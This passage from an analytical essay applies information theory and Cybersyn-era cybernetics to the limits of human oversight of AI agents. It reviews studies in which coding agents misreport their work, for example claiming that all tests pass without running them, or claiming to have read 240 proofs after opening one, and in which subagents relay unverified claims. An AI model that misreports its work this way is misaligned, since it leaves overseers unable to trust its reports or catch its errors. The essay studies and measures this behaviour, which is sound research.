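Espejo recalls that industrial engineers drew the flow charts and agreed the indicators with managers and workers. Beer describes the same plan but was uneasy about how the teams carried it out. He wrote that Chilean professionals tended to treat workers with some condescension, and that the teams clearly didn't always consult workers in the intended spirit. Both men were insiders, and Beer's admission counts against his own project, so the engineers probably had more influence over the choice of indicators than the design allowed for.

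It is less clear how much of the system was running. A temporary version of the filter was working in March 1972. In May, when computer time was scarce, the team needed a week to tune it for eight indicators. By July it was routinely processing thirty, or roughly three plants' worth. The permanent version produced its first printout in November. But Beer also says that by about the end of 1972, about 70 per cent of the nationalised economy, or about 400 enterprises, was "operating this system" through the telex network. At ten indicators each, that would mean at least 4,000 a day. He doesn't say how many the filter was processing by then, so the 70 per cent figure may mostly describe connections to the network.

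In April 1973, Beer told his colleagues that whether they had succeeded depended on the goal. He said they had built the tools they set out to build, and managers might yet act on them. The benefit to ordinary people was ambiguous, since someone could turn parts of the system into instruments of oppression, and the hope of a new system of government had failed. Critics have called the project technocratic, or science fiction. Some say the operations room had many screens but no means of sending decisions out, which in Ashby's terms is attenuation without amplification. Espejo accepts that some of this may be fair, but blames the rush of the last few months. Medina (2015), in *Rethinking algorithmic regulation*, points out that nobody knows how the system would have worked in the long term.

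Espejo concludes that Cybersyn's great contribution was the Viable System Model, not its technology. After the coup he moved to Britain and founded a company that sold an updated version of the filter. His clients, including a division of the chemical firm Hoechst, cared less about the software than about understanding how their own organisations worked. Most were large firms with their own computer departments, so their preference doesn't show that the filter was of little use to others.

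Espejo came to think that variety engineering mattered more, the deliberate design of attenuation and amplification between managers, organisation and environment. The people closest to a problem should deal with most of its variety, leaving managers only the residue. He applied this standard to a later project in Uruguay, which used the same filter to track figures for President Sanguinetti. He found the results impressive, but told the project's leader that they amounted to an information system, which might make a society more efficient without making it more effective. A better filter helps managers notice trouble, but it doesn't give anyone on the factory floor more power to fix it.

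### Choosing before the data flow

Cybersyn's teams chose their indicators in advance and marked them on a chart, so anyone could see which boxes had no measurement. Such gaps are much harder to spot in a summary whose author decides each day what to mention. The October stoppage shows the weakness of the method, since a list drawn up in advance reflects what its authors expected to matter.

The program compared each new figure with about sixty earlier ones, so an indicator added in the middle of a crisis would need two months of daily figures to establish what was normal. Old records could have supplied the earlier figures, but many of the foreign managers who left after nationalisation had taken their plants' records with them, and Beer planned to throw the new data away. A firm that started counting deleted tests only after one of its AI agents had hidden a serious fault would face the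 same wait, unless it had kept the action logs.

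## How much can a summary leave out before oversight fails?

Each of Cybersyn's plants could send at most about 80 bits a day. Whether that is enough depends on how uncertain the managers are beforehand and how many different actions they may have to take. Information theory provides a way to calculate the minimum number of bits needed, using entropy and mutual information.

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. It is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions that a skilled questioner needs to find out which state a system is in. It equals the sum, over all states, of each state's probability *p* times log₂(1/*p*). For example, an agent might succeed in half of its sessions, partly succeed in a quarter, fail in an eighth and crash in an eighth. One question identifies a success, two identify a partial success, and three identify a failure or a crash. The average is 1.75 questions,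 so the entropy is 1.75 bits. It would be 2 bits if all four results were equally likely.

*Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) explains mutual information as the reduction in uncertainty about one thing that comes from knowing another. Suppose a light shows only whether a session succeeded. It leaves no uncertainty about the result in half of all cases and 1.5 bits in the other half, an average of 0.75 bits. The light therefore provides 1.75 − 0.75 = 1 bit of information about the result.

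### The limit on what an overseer can achieve

Let *D* be the state of the AI system (Ashby's "disturbance"), *S* the summary, *R* the overseer's response and *E* the outcome. Assume that the state and the response together determine the outcome, that the overseer learns about the state only through the summary, and that for any fixed response, different states give different outcomes. H(*D*|*R*) is the uncertainty about the state that remains, on average, after learning the response, and I(*D*;*R*) is the mutual information between the state and the response.

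The limit follows in four steps:

1. H(*E*) ≥ H(*E*|*R*). Knowing the response can't make the outcome harder to predict, on average.
2. H(*E*|*R*) = H(*D*|*R*). For a given response, each state has its own outcome. Anyone who knows the outcome can therefore work out the state, and anyone who knows the state can work out the outcome, so the two uncertainties are equal.
3. H(*D*|*R*) = H(*D*) − I(*D*;*R*). This is just the definition of mutual information, rearranged.
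4. H(*D*) − I(*D*;*R*) ≥ H(*D*) − I(*D*;*S*). The response can't carry more information about the state than the summary did, because the overseer had no other source.

Putting the steps together gives:

H(*E*) ≥ H(*D*) − I(*D*;*S*)

The uncertainty in the outcome is at least the uncertainty about the system minus the information in the summary. If the system has eight equally likely states (3 bits) and the summary carries 1 bit, at least 2 bits of uncertainty remain in the outcome, however skilled the overseer is.

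Ashby proved a result equivalent to the first three steps, though his version has no separate summary. He noted that the limit is lowest when the state fully determines the response. Varied responses are useless if they don't depend on the state. For example, a reviewer who rolls dice to decide which sessions to reject makes varied decisions, but I(*D*;*R*) is zero.

The limit also applies to what the overseer can send out. In one of Ashby's exercises, ten signallers each send a general 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, in a code that carries 2 bits a letter, so he can receive 576,000 bits a day. But he can dictate orders at only 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits a day. More signallers would not increase the maximum control he could achieve, just as Beer's psychiatrists, who had only five treatments, gained nothing from finer diagnoses.

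### Several summaries in a row

Step 4 is an example of the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing a message can't increase the information it carries about its source. The overseer produced the response from the summary alone, so the summary and response together carry no more information about the state than the summary does. They also carry at least as much as the response does by itself, so the response can't carry more than the summary.

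The same argument applies to every further layer, so in the invented firm, the information about what the agents did can only stay the same or shrink as it passes from the logs to the self-reports, the dashboard, the weekly page and the regulator's form. A better analyst can't restore a distinction that the dashboard removed. If the analyst asks a language model to expand the dashboard's twelve figures into ten pages, the result may include sensible remarks about software, but the analyst still can't learn from it which sessions failed.

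A chain of summaries can lose more information than any one of its layers would alone. Suppose the system's state consists of three independent facts, a self-report gives the first two, and a dashboard can show only the last two. Each layer can carry two facts, but only the second fact gets through both.

The inequality assumes that each layer gets its information only from the layer before it. A compliance officer who opens the logs or phones an engineer has another source. *The CASE Framework* proposes a permanent shortcut for AI agents, modelled on Beer's algedonic signal, that would send certain alerts past the usual tiers and straight to the accountable executive. This would prevent the layers in between from diluting bad news, but an alert that depends on the agent's self-report would still miss whatever the agent left out.

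### When the state doesn't matter

Taken at face value, the limit would make oversight of the invented firm hopeless. Its dashboard can lose more than 990 of the 1,000 bits in a day's pattern of failures, which would leave at least that much uncertainty in the outcomes.

The weak point is the assumption that different states always give different outcomes. Many states are harmless whatever the overseer does. If two sessions differ only in the order the agent opened some files, accepting either has the same result. Step 2 then fails, because someone who knows the response and the outcome still can't tell which state produced it.

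Ashby calculated that the limit falls by log₂ *k* if *k* states share each outcome under any given response. Suppose a session has 1,024 possible states (10 bits), but each outcome can come from 128 of them (7 bits). Only 3 bits of variety then need a response, so a 3-bit summary might be enough.

*The CASE Framework* gives this point too little weight when it argues that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". It argues that the variety of agents' behaviour grows combinatorially with the number of agents, their tools and their autonomy, while human cognitive variety stays fixed. That argument covers behaviour in general, whereas the paper's own inequality correctly refers only to behaviour *requiring regulation*. Ten times as many agents might produce ten times as many harmless variations and no new kind of trouble, or they might interfere with one another in new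 and harmful ways. Counting states can't show which of these happens, so it has to be tested empirically.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, prove a more general limit. A controller that observes a system can reduce the system's entropy by at most the amount a controller acting blind could, plus the mutual information it gathers. Suppose a switch is equally likely to be up or down, and a controller can only leave it or flip it. Acting blind, the controller can't reduce the entropy, but one bit of information lets it make sure the switch ends in the up position. If the controller could force the switch up from either position, it would need no information. Similarly, restoring a clean copy of a test database every night undoes whatever the agents did to it, without anyone having to read a report first.

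Outcomes can be predictable and still bad. A reader of *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a blog post on related mathematics, objected that minimising entropy makes outcomes cluster but doesn't determine where. For example, a heating system that always holds a room at 5 °C is perfectly predictable, but it leaves the occupants too cold. The limit can show that a summary is too small, but to show that one is good enough, we need to know which response is right in each state.

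### Which two bits?

Suppose three facts describe a session: *a*, whether the agent changed the payments code; *b*, whether any test failed; and *c*, whether the session lasted more than an hour. All eight combinations are equally likely, and the right response depends only on *a* and *b*.

| Payments code changed (*a*) | A test failed (*b*) | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Accept the work |
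| No | Yes | Return it to the agent |
| Yes | No | Send it to a senior engineer |
| Yes | Yes | Undo the changes |

An overseer who receives the two-bit summary (*a*, *b*) can respond correctly every time, but one who receives the two bits (*a*, *c*) is right only 50% of the time. If the second summary shows a long session that changed the payments code, the overseer has to choose between calling the engineer and undoing the changes, and knowing the session's length doesn't help. With no summary, the overseer would be right 25% of the time.

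Both summaries carry 2 of the 3 bits, so counting bits can't separate them, even though only *a* and *b* are decision-relevant. One improvement is to measure information about the right response instead of about the whole state. By that measure, (*a*, *b*) carries 2 bits and (*a*, *c*) carries 1.

Which summary is better depends on the decision. If the overseer instead has to decide whether to charge a client for extra machine time, only *c* matters. The summary (*a*, *c*) then allows a correct decision every time, while (*a*, *b*) does so only half the time.

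This is a problem for anyone who must write a summary before knowing how it will be used. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth analyses a decision-maker who receives some data, keeps a summary of it, and only later learns which decision they face. Suppose that whenever two sets of data imply different probabilities for the state of the system, the best choice differs for at least one possible decision. Wentworth proves that the smallest summary allowing the best choice in every case must then preserve all of those probabilities. In the example above, it would have to keep *a*, *b* and *c*.

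A summary meant to convey the system's state can still leave out anything that has no bearing on that state, such as the wording of log entries. But if the regulator might later ask about almost anything, the firm can't shorten its records much without risking the loss of something the regulator will ask about.

### When is one summary better for every decision?

Sometimes one summary is better than another whatever the decision. *Coarse-Graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) states the statistician David Blackwell's theorem about when this happens in terms of garbling. One signal is a garbling of another if someone could produce it from the other signal alone, perhaps with added randomness. By Blackwell's theorem, a signal is at least as good as its rival for every decision, and for all probabilities of the underlying states, if and only if the rival is a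 garbling of it.

The easier half of the proof is that if the summary *a* is a garbling of (*a*, *b*), an overseer who has (*a*, *b*) can always ignore *b* and decide as they would with *a* alone. The harder half shows that if neither signal is a garbling of the other, as with (*a*, *b*) and (*a*, *c*), each is better for some decision.

The theorem implies that if a program could have written an agent's self-report from the action log alone, the log is at least as useful as the self-report for every decision. But the self-report may also explain why the agent chose one repair over another, and the log may not contain that reason. In that case, neither record is a garbling of the other, and an overseer could benefit from having both.

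Blackwell's theorem assumes an ideal reader, who takes in the whole signal without time or effort and makes the best possible use of it. So it doesn't show that a manager with ten minutes will decide better with 59 log entries than with a good paragraph.

More information in bits is not enough to satisfy the theorem. Rauh and colleagues give an example that is easy to adapt to agents. Suppose that of eight sessions, three are harmless, three need undoing and two need reporting to the security team. The overseer can either undo a session or report it, and neither action damages a harmless session. Two monitors each show green or red, as follows.

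| Kind of session | Monitor X green | Monitor X red | Monitor Y green | Monitor Y red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Needs undoing | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Needs reporting | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

With monitor X, the overseer does best by undoing on green and reporting on red, which deals correctly with four of the five sessions that matter. With monitor Y, the overseer can deal correctly with only three. Yet Y carries about 0.66 bits of information about the session, while X carries about 0.31. Much of Y's extra information is about which sessions are harmless, which the overseer doesn't need.

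Monitor X also shows that it matters when categories are merged. It treats harmless sessions and sessions that need undoing alike, showing green for two-thirds of each. Rauh and colleagues point out that X is what Y would become if somebody merged those two categories before the noisy measurement. Merging categories after the measurement can never improve an ideal overseer's decisions, but merging them beforehand sometimes can. Rauh and colleagues find this paradoxical, and it happens only in carefully constructed cases. Still, it means that two dashboards can't be compared simply by how many bits they carry.

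### Why averages hide rare dangers

Suppose one session in 1,000 leaks customer data, and a flag on each session shows whether it did. The flag's entropy is 0.001 × log₂(1,000) + 0.999 × log₂(1/0.999), or about 0.011 bits. A flag that reports a leak conveys almost 10 bits, but leaks are so rare that the average stays low. By contrast, if agents use two programming languages equally often, naming the language conveys one bit every time.

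Suppose a self-report has room for four statements, and its author chooses the ones that convey the most information on average. The author will give the programming language much higher priority than the leak. Scoring the summaries for accuracy doesn't help, because an author who always writes "no leak" is right 99.9% of the time.

The same calculation shows that keeping the warning takes little space. With efficient coding, the flags for all 1,000 daily sessions need only about 11 bits, roughly enough to give the number of a single session. A firm could send its managers one line naming the session that leaked, rather than waste their attention on a line about leaks for every session.

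To decide what to keep, the firm needs a loss function, which assigns an amount of harm to each combination of state and response. For each summary, the overseer chooses the response with the lowest expected harm. The value of a distinction is how much the average harm rises when summaries leave it out.

For example, suppose a leak costs £100,000 unless somebody checks the session, and a check costs £20 and always prevents the harm. Without the flag, the firm does best to check every session for £20, because ignoring leaks would cost an average of £100 a session. With the flag, it checks only the leaking sessions, at an average cost of 2p a session, so the flag saves £19.98 a session. Suppose also that the programming language determines which reviewer to use, and that choosing the wrong one costs £2. Without knowing the language, the firm would choose wrongly half the time, so that information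 is worth £1 a session. The 0.011-bit flag is therefore worth about twenty times as much as the one-bit fact about the language.

These rankings depend heavily on the estimates. If a leak costs only £1,000, ignoring leaks costs £1 a session on average, and the flag saves 98p, slightly less than the name of the programming language saves. Whoever sets the figure for harm therefore strongly influences what the summary leaves out.

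Mathematicians have also tried to build importance into entropy itself, by multiplying each term in the entropy formula by a weight. According to *On Weighted Generalized Entropy for Double Truncated Distribution* (2020), Belis and Guiaşu argued in 1968 that an event removes two kinds of uncertainty, one about its probability and one about its usefulness for a goal. *Weighted entropy* (2017) adds that two equally rare events can differ greatly in importance. If a leak gets a weight of 1,000 and everything else a weight of 1, the leak flag scores about 10 and the programming language still scores 1.

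This is a convenient way to rank candidates for a summary, but *Learning What Information to Give in Partially Observed Domains* (2018) notes that weighted entropy is no longer an expected amount of information. The limit derived above therefore doesn't automatically apply to it. The weights, which are assigned to states, also don't account for how the overseer can respond. If the overseer could do nothing to limit a leak, the flag would still score highly, whereas a loss function would correctly give it no value for that decision.

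Rarity is a poor guide to which events are harmful. *Importance of Small Probability Events in Big Data* (2019), a survey, describes compression methods that preserve rare events and discard some of the normal ones. These methods would probably preserve the leak, but they would also preserve a session in which an agent wrote a harmless script in an obscure language. If agents deleted tests every day, the methods might discard the records of those deletions.

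### What recent models of AI oversight add

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) applies similar mathematics to the human feedback used to train language models. In Cao's model, a person's values shape an internal judgement, which shapes the feedback. Each stage has a limited capacity, so by the data processing inequality, the feedback can't carry more information about the person's values than the narrower stage allows. Someone may notice that an answer is subtly misleading, but if they can only choose "good" or "bad", their feedback can carry at most 1 bit.

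Cao then derives a minimum error rate from Fano's inequality, a standard result that links missing information to mistakes. In the simplest case, there are *M* equally likely targets, each with a different right action. If the feedback carries *C* bits, the error rate is at least 1 − (*C* + 1)/log₂ *M*. With 1,024 targets and 4 bits of feedback, at least half of the actions will be wrong. The limit is weak when there are only a few targets. The summary (*a*, *c*) gives 1 bit of relevant information for choosing among four possible responses, so the formula gives a minimum of zero, but the real error rate is 50%.

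Cao concludes that collecting more labels can't by itself reduce errors below the limit. This holds in the model, where each label concerns a new target and each action relies on one piece of feedback. In practice, a second opinion can still help, because two reviewers who notice different things in the same session can provide more information together than either does alone. The model also requires the targets to be clearly separable, so that the right action for one is harmful for any other. It therefore excludes cases where confusing two targets does no harm, which make real oversight easier. Cao doesn't measure anyone's capacity, and lists doing so as a priority for future work.

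*Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) models chains of delegation, in which one AI system's output goes to another and reviewers correct some of the errors. It proves that such a chain can carry no more information than its weakest stage. It also says that some simple chains can reach this limit, which seems too optimistic if each stage just passes its results on. Suppose two stages each get a random 10% of yes-or-no items wrong. Together they get 18% wrong rather than 20%, because two errors on the same item cancel out. Either stage alone could carry about 0.53 bits per item, but the chain can carry only about 0.32.

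The paper's more practical contribution is the idea of masking, where corrections hide the weakness of the system being corrected. In Azevedo's example, an agent is right 67% of the time and a reviewer catches 70% of its errors, so 90% of the finished work is correct. A dashboard that shows only the 90% makes this agent look the same as one that is right 90% of the time by itself. The difference matters because the firm might remove the reviewer. Azevedo recommends recording results before and after correction.

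He also calculates how much review a given standard requires. If an agent is right 55% of the time and reviewers catch 65% of the errors they look at, the reviewers must check at least 85% of its output to make 80% of the finished work correct, however they allocate their time.

Azevedo acknowledges the model's limits. It treats every result as either right or wrong, so a typing error counts the same as a data leak. It assumes that stages fail independently. It also assumes that agents don't adapt to the reviewer, so it can't cover an agent that chooses its summary strategically. The tests are mostly simulations that share the theory's assumptions, along with one reconstructed software workflow. They show that the formulas agree with the simulator, but they don't show that real firms behave this way.

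*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives a conceptual account without measurements. It distinguishes intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, from effective variety, which is what it will actually do. In the paper's example, a heating system is powerful enough for a blizzard, but its settings never let it run at full power. The paper argues that Ashby's law applies to effective variety. It adds that timing matters too, since a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year can't control a room, however powerful its heater.

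In the derivation above, I(*D*;*S*) is how much information the overseer receives, and I(*D*;*R*) is how much of it affects the response. No improvement to the summary can repair the loss between the two. Suppose a reviewer has the four responses in the table, but accepts 97% of sessions and uses each of the other three responses 1% of the time. Four equally common responses could carry 2 bits per session, but this reviewer's responses can carry at most about 0.24 bits.

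A reviewer who accepts 97% of sessions may be doing the job well, if the other 3% are the ones that should be rejected. But rejecting 3% at random would produce the same approval rate and contribute nothing. To tell the two apart, the firm would have to compare a sample of accepted and rejected sessions with the logs.

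## How much of an agent's work do its own reports carry, and how accurately?

In the invented firm, every later summary depends on the agents' self-reports. Those reports are also among the easiest summaries to test, because researchers can compare each one with the session's action log, as several groups did in 2026.

An agent's self-report can leave something out (omission), as when the agent deletes a test and doesn't mention it, or state something false (distortion), as when it writes that all tests pass although it never ran them. Readers can partly guard against omission, because they know a short message can't cover an hour's work and can ask about the rest, but a false statement gives them no reason to ask.

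Mutual information doesn't distinguish between the two faults. Suppose tests pass in half of all sessions, and an agent always reports the opposite result. Its reports carry a full bit of information about the tests, because someone who knew of this habit could reverse every message. But an overseer who believes the messages is wrong every time. To detect distortion, researchers have to compare the literal meaning of the reports with the record.

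### What the reports leave out

The best evidence on omission comes from the SWE-chat corpus. Developers contribute by installing Entire, an open-source tool that records their coding-agent sessions and links each one to the code they finally save. *SWE-chat* covers only public projects whose developers opted in, so it mostly represents early adopters. It held almost 18,000 sessions by September 2026. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a release of 5,851 sessions, in which agents made 355,942 tool calls. About 83% of the sessions used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

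They took the agent's final message in each session as its self-report, had a language model split it into separate claims, and tried to match each claim to an action in the log. If a claim named a file or a command, a simple rule matched it to the first log entry containing that name. If the agent claimed not to have touched a file, a rule checked that no logged action touched it. Rules settled about 45% of the claims. For nearly all the rest, a language model judged whether any action in the session supported the claim.

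In the 5,115 sessions with both a log and a usable self-report, the mean omission rate was 0.906, so on average a report referred to about 9% of the agent's actions.

Much of the high omission rate follows from the method, which matches each claim to at most one action. "Updated all twelve handlers" counts as a reference to one edit, even if it describes twelve. A report with four claims about a session of 59 actions therefore can't have an omission rate below 55/59, or 0.93, even if every claim is accurate and well chosen. The median rate was 0.949, which in a session of that length means that three actions had a matching claim. The omission rate thus largely measures how short the report is compared with the log.

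The adjudicator probably introduced an error in the opposite direction. To test it, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich judged 99 of the claims it had judged, by hand and without looking at its verdicts. They found support in the log for 36 claims, while the adjudicator had found support for 66. Their verdicts matched the adjudicator's on 56% of the claims, and about 45% would have matched by chance. Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.185.

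Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accepted that the adjudicator had failed this test. They still report its estimate that 35.3% of claims are unsupported by the logs, but draw no conclusion from it. The omission rate also depends partly on how the adjudicator matched claims to actions. Because the adjudicator erred in the agents' favour, it may have matched some claims to actions that those claims didn't describe. The true omission rate under the same counting rule could therefore be higher than 0.906.

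The study also measured how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report. A language model listed the actions it inferred from the report alone, sorted into six types such as reading, writing and running commands. The list was given an F1 score, which combines the share of listed actions that were right with the share of real actions that were listed. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The mean score was 0.202 and the median 0.143.

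A short list also keeps this score low, even if every item is accurate. If the model lists five actions and all of them match a log of 59, F1 is 2 × 5 ÷ (5 + 59), or about 0.16, which is close to the median. The researchers had also told the model not to add steps that a competent agent would plausibly have taken. A programmer would add some of these automatically, since an agent that fixed a bug in a file has almost certainly opened it.

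### When a high omission rate matters

A high omission rate isn't a failure in itself, because many actions don't affect any decision the overseer has to make. A developer who wants a bug fixed doesn't need the names of the forty files the agent searched to find it. But the rate weights every action equally, so omitting the deletion of a customer database counts the same as omitting one file search.

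An overseer needs to know how often reports leave out actions that matter to a decision. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich provide a starting point by searching the logs for commands that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a folder and its contents or overwriting a project's shared history. They found 1,148, or 0.3% of all actions. At that rate, the invented firm's agents would run about 190 such commands a day. Many would be harmless, such as clearing out temporary files, but one person could read the whole list.

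The omission rate also rises too little in sessions that go badly, if at all, for a reviewer to treat a thin report as a warning. The paper is inconsistent about whether it rises. According to the abstract, omission did not depend on whether the session later needed human correction. But the results show that omission was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed lines the agent had written, after allowing for the length of the session and the number of actions and claims. The difference is statistically significant (*p* < 0.001), but in a session of 59 actions it amounts to about one more unmentioned action.

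### Reports that follow the plan

Agents often write down a plan before they start. In the 2,646 sessions where Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a usable plan and a log, agents abandoned an average of 28% of their planned steps. Developers were no more likely to correct the work of agents that departed from their plans, so the departures weren't a sign of trouble. They also let the researchers test whether an agent's report matches what it did or what it had planned to do.

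They turned the plan, the log and the report into sequences of the six action types. To get an index, they calculated the share of the report's sequence that appeared, in the same order, in the plan, and subtracted the share that appeared in the log. A positive index means that the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the logged work. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file but doesn't run the tests, then reports an edit and a test run. The plan contains both reported steps and the log contains only one, so the index is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

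The median index was exactly zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the index rose as the agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. Where they departed furthest, the typical report was closer to the plan than to the log.

Part of this trend follows from the definition. The index can be positive only if the agent departs from its plan, because when an agent carries out every planned step in order, anything the report shares with the plan is also in the log. The typical index did turn positive in the sessions with the largest departures, which is better evidence because the definition doesn't require it. However, the six types are too coarse to capture some departures. An agent that planned to edit one file and edited another would appear to have kept to its plan.

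Some of the claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand described work the agents had not done. One agent wrote "All tests pass", but its log contained only searches through the test files and no test run. Another reported creating a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project), although it had only inspected existing records. Both agents reported finishing a step that would normally complete the job.

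### Claiming to have read everything

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks in which a false report would be easy to detect. Its test suite, OverclaimBench, has five scenarios. In three, the agent reviews code: a billing service's security, the configuration of a firm's infrastructure, and whether a payments service is ready for release. In the other two, it vets a collection of mathematical proofs or plans a software team's next weeks of work from a backlog of documents. In each scenario, the agent has 100 to 519 files to review and is asked for a one-page brief that includes how it scoped its review.

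The researchers ran twelve models 20 times on each scenario. One model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. They counted a file as touched if the agent's tool results included at least one line unique to that file. This standard is very lenient, since an agent could get credit for a 200-line file after seeing one line. Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9%. The files fitted within the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of all eight proprietary models, so lack of room does not explain their failures.

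A language model then judged how the agent had described its coverage in each incomplete run. In 409 runs the agent explicitly and falsely claimed a complete review, and in 213 it did not disclose the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both groups misleading, a total of 80.4% of the incomplete runs. In the other 152, the agent admitted that it hadn't covered everything.

In an extreme case from the proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Undisclosed gaps can be harder to spot than false statements. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. This was true, but it had never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file doesn't show its contents to the agent. A reader would probably assume that it had read them all, so the omission has much the same effect as a false statement.

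An honest report can be short. In one proof review, Claude Opus 5 said it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and that the main gap was the 113 unread proofs in one folder. A reader could have assigned those 113 to someone else.

The researchers also planted one to four defects in each scenario, such as a fraud alarm whose response someone had switched off, and checked how many the agents reported.

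| Agent's coverage and how it described it | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 342 of 1,055 (32%) |
| Incomplete, gap admitted | 152 | 367 of 478 (77%) |
| Incomplete, gap undisclosed | 213 | 273 of 650 (42%) |
| Incomplete, complete review claimed | 409 | 720 of 1,237 (58%) |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. Detection depended heavily on what an agent had read, and the false claim itself didn't cause the misses. Agents reported a defect 83% of the time when they had seen all the lines needed to identify it, and 2% of the time otherwise. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects, but their readers knew the review was unfinished, whereas a false claim of completeness removes the reader's reason to look again.

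In the first row of the table, agents that touched every file still missed a third of the defects. Some had read very little of each file, and others had seen a defect without reporting it. In a separate check, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof and asked it to sign off. When it wrongly approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form, as though it had read the standard argument instead of the one it was given. This fits Dan Davies's reading of Beer, since the model had the text but didn't register the difference that mattered.

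These rates apply to long, tedious reviews. The researchers made the scenarios demanding partly because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the scenarios mostly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it. The judge assessed each incomplete run eight times and gave the same verdict every time for 91% of them, which shows that it was consistent but not that its verdicts were correct.

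### When one report is built from others

An agent can hand part of its work to subagents, which are copies of itself or other models that work separately. Yang, He and colleagues note that subagents return condensed summaries to the main agent. The main agent's report is then partly a summary of summaries. In *SWE-chat*, the agent delegated at least one task in 48% of Claude Code sessions.

Smyth and colleagues tested the effect of delegation in another 1,200 runs across six models. They required the agent to use subagents in half of the runs and forbade it in the other half. They counted a file as touched if either the main agent or a subagent had seen one of its unique lines.

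Delegation raised the average share of files touched from 87% to 97% and the share of planted defects reported from 50% to 70%. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. This rise was clear for the Claude models, while the GPT models were already close to 100%.

| Result | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 258 | 405 |
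| Incomplete, gap admitted | 66 | 12 |
| Incomplete and misleading | 276 | 183 |
| Total | 600 | 600 |

With subagents, the number of misleading reports fell by a third. Among reports that admitted no gap, 52% were misleading without subagents and 31% with them, so an overseer who has to rely on one report is better off with the delegated review. But the number of honest warnings also fell, from 66 to 12.

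One possible explanation is that the main agent doesn't know about the gaps. If a subagent receives fifty files, reads forty and reports that it has reviewed the batch, the main agent can't learn from that message that ten were left unread. The experiment didn't test this, because it compared the files only with the final report, not with the messages in between. The incomplete reviews in the two conditions may also differ in other ways, since delegation completed many reviews that would otherwise have been incomplete. But Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

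The main agent can avoid the problem by checking the subagent's findings against the source. In one infrastructure review, Claude Fable 5 gave the monitoring files to a subagent, which found the disabled fraud alarm. Fable 5 checked this and the subagent's other major findings itself before including them, and told the user which parts of the review it had delegated.

When one agent builds another, the customer can also receive false reports from both. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to create or modify other agents to a customer's specification. Some of the builders' final reports claimed work that the builders' own records contradicted, including 6 of the 42 reports on agents built from scratch. Of the 33 modified agents delivered, 13 later reported outcomes that contradicted their own records.

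### False claims in ordinary work

OverclaimBench uses artificial tasks, so it can't show how often developers receive false reports in their daily work. To find out, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) returned to the SWE-chat corpus in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They picked 500 sessions at random and took one report from each where they could, which gave them 435 reports of work. One researcher compared every report with the records that preceded it, and another checked the result.

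They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established. The absence of a test did not by itself make a claim unfaithful. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Of these, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

Yang and colleagues don't offer this as an estimate for the whole corpus. They picked one report per session, so a report from a long session was less likely to be included than one from a short session. They counted only the claims they could identify as false and left some unresolved, so the actual share of false claims in these reports may be higher. Sessions whose output the developer abandoned may also have left no log.

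To find out what kinds of false claim agents make, the researchers studied a separate set of 339 claims. In each case, a user had challenged the claim and the agent had then admitted it was wrong or unsupported. They sorted the claims into four categories and eleven narrower types, and a claim could belong to more than one category.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent reported "Done" after pushing its changes to the wrong repository |
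| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio component for silence without ruling out the others |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported that a fix was in a pull request that had merged an hour before the fix existed |

Agents that overstated their success had usually done real work. In the first example, the agent had merged the changes correctly and 225 tests had passed, but the changes never reached the place where the user needed them. In nearly half of the claims in this category, part of the job was missing. In others, the agent promised that the software would work under a condition it didn't handle, or treated an intermediate step as proof of the final result. One agent tested a plugin with a simulated version of its host program and assured the user that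 it would start normally, but it hung when the user immediately tried it.

An agent can also misattribute evidence, applying a sound result to the wrong thing. One agent reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy". The health check had succeeded, but on the old version, which was still running. In terms of Beer's map references, the agent read the map correctly but gave the wrong square. A dashboard that counted successful health checks would have repeated the mistake.

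Overstated success probably makes up a smaller share of errors than the table shows. Yang and colleagues could only study errors that somebody noticed and the agent conceded, and some errors are easier to notice than others. Users see that a plugin hangs as soon as they try it, but they may never discover that an explanation of a past failure was wrong. The researchers also had to leave out 56 claims because they couldn't tell from the records what had happened.

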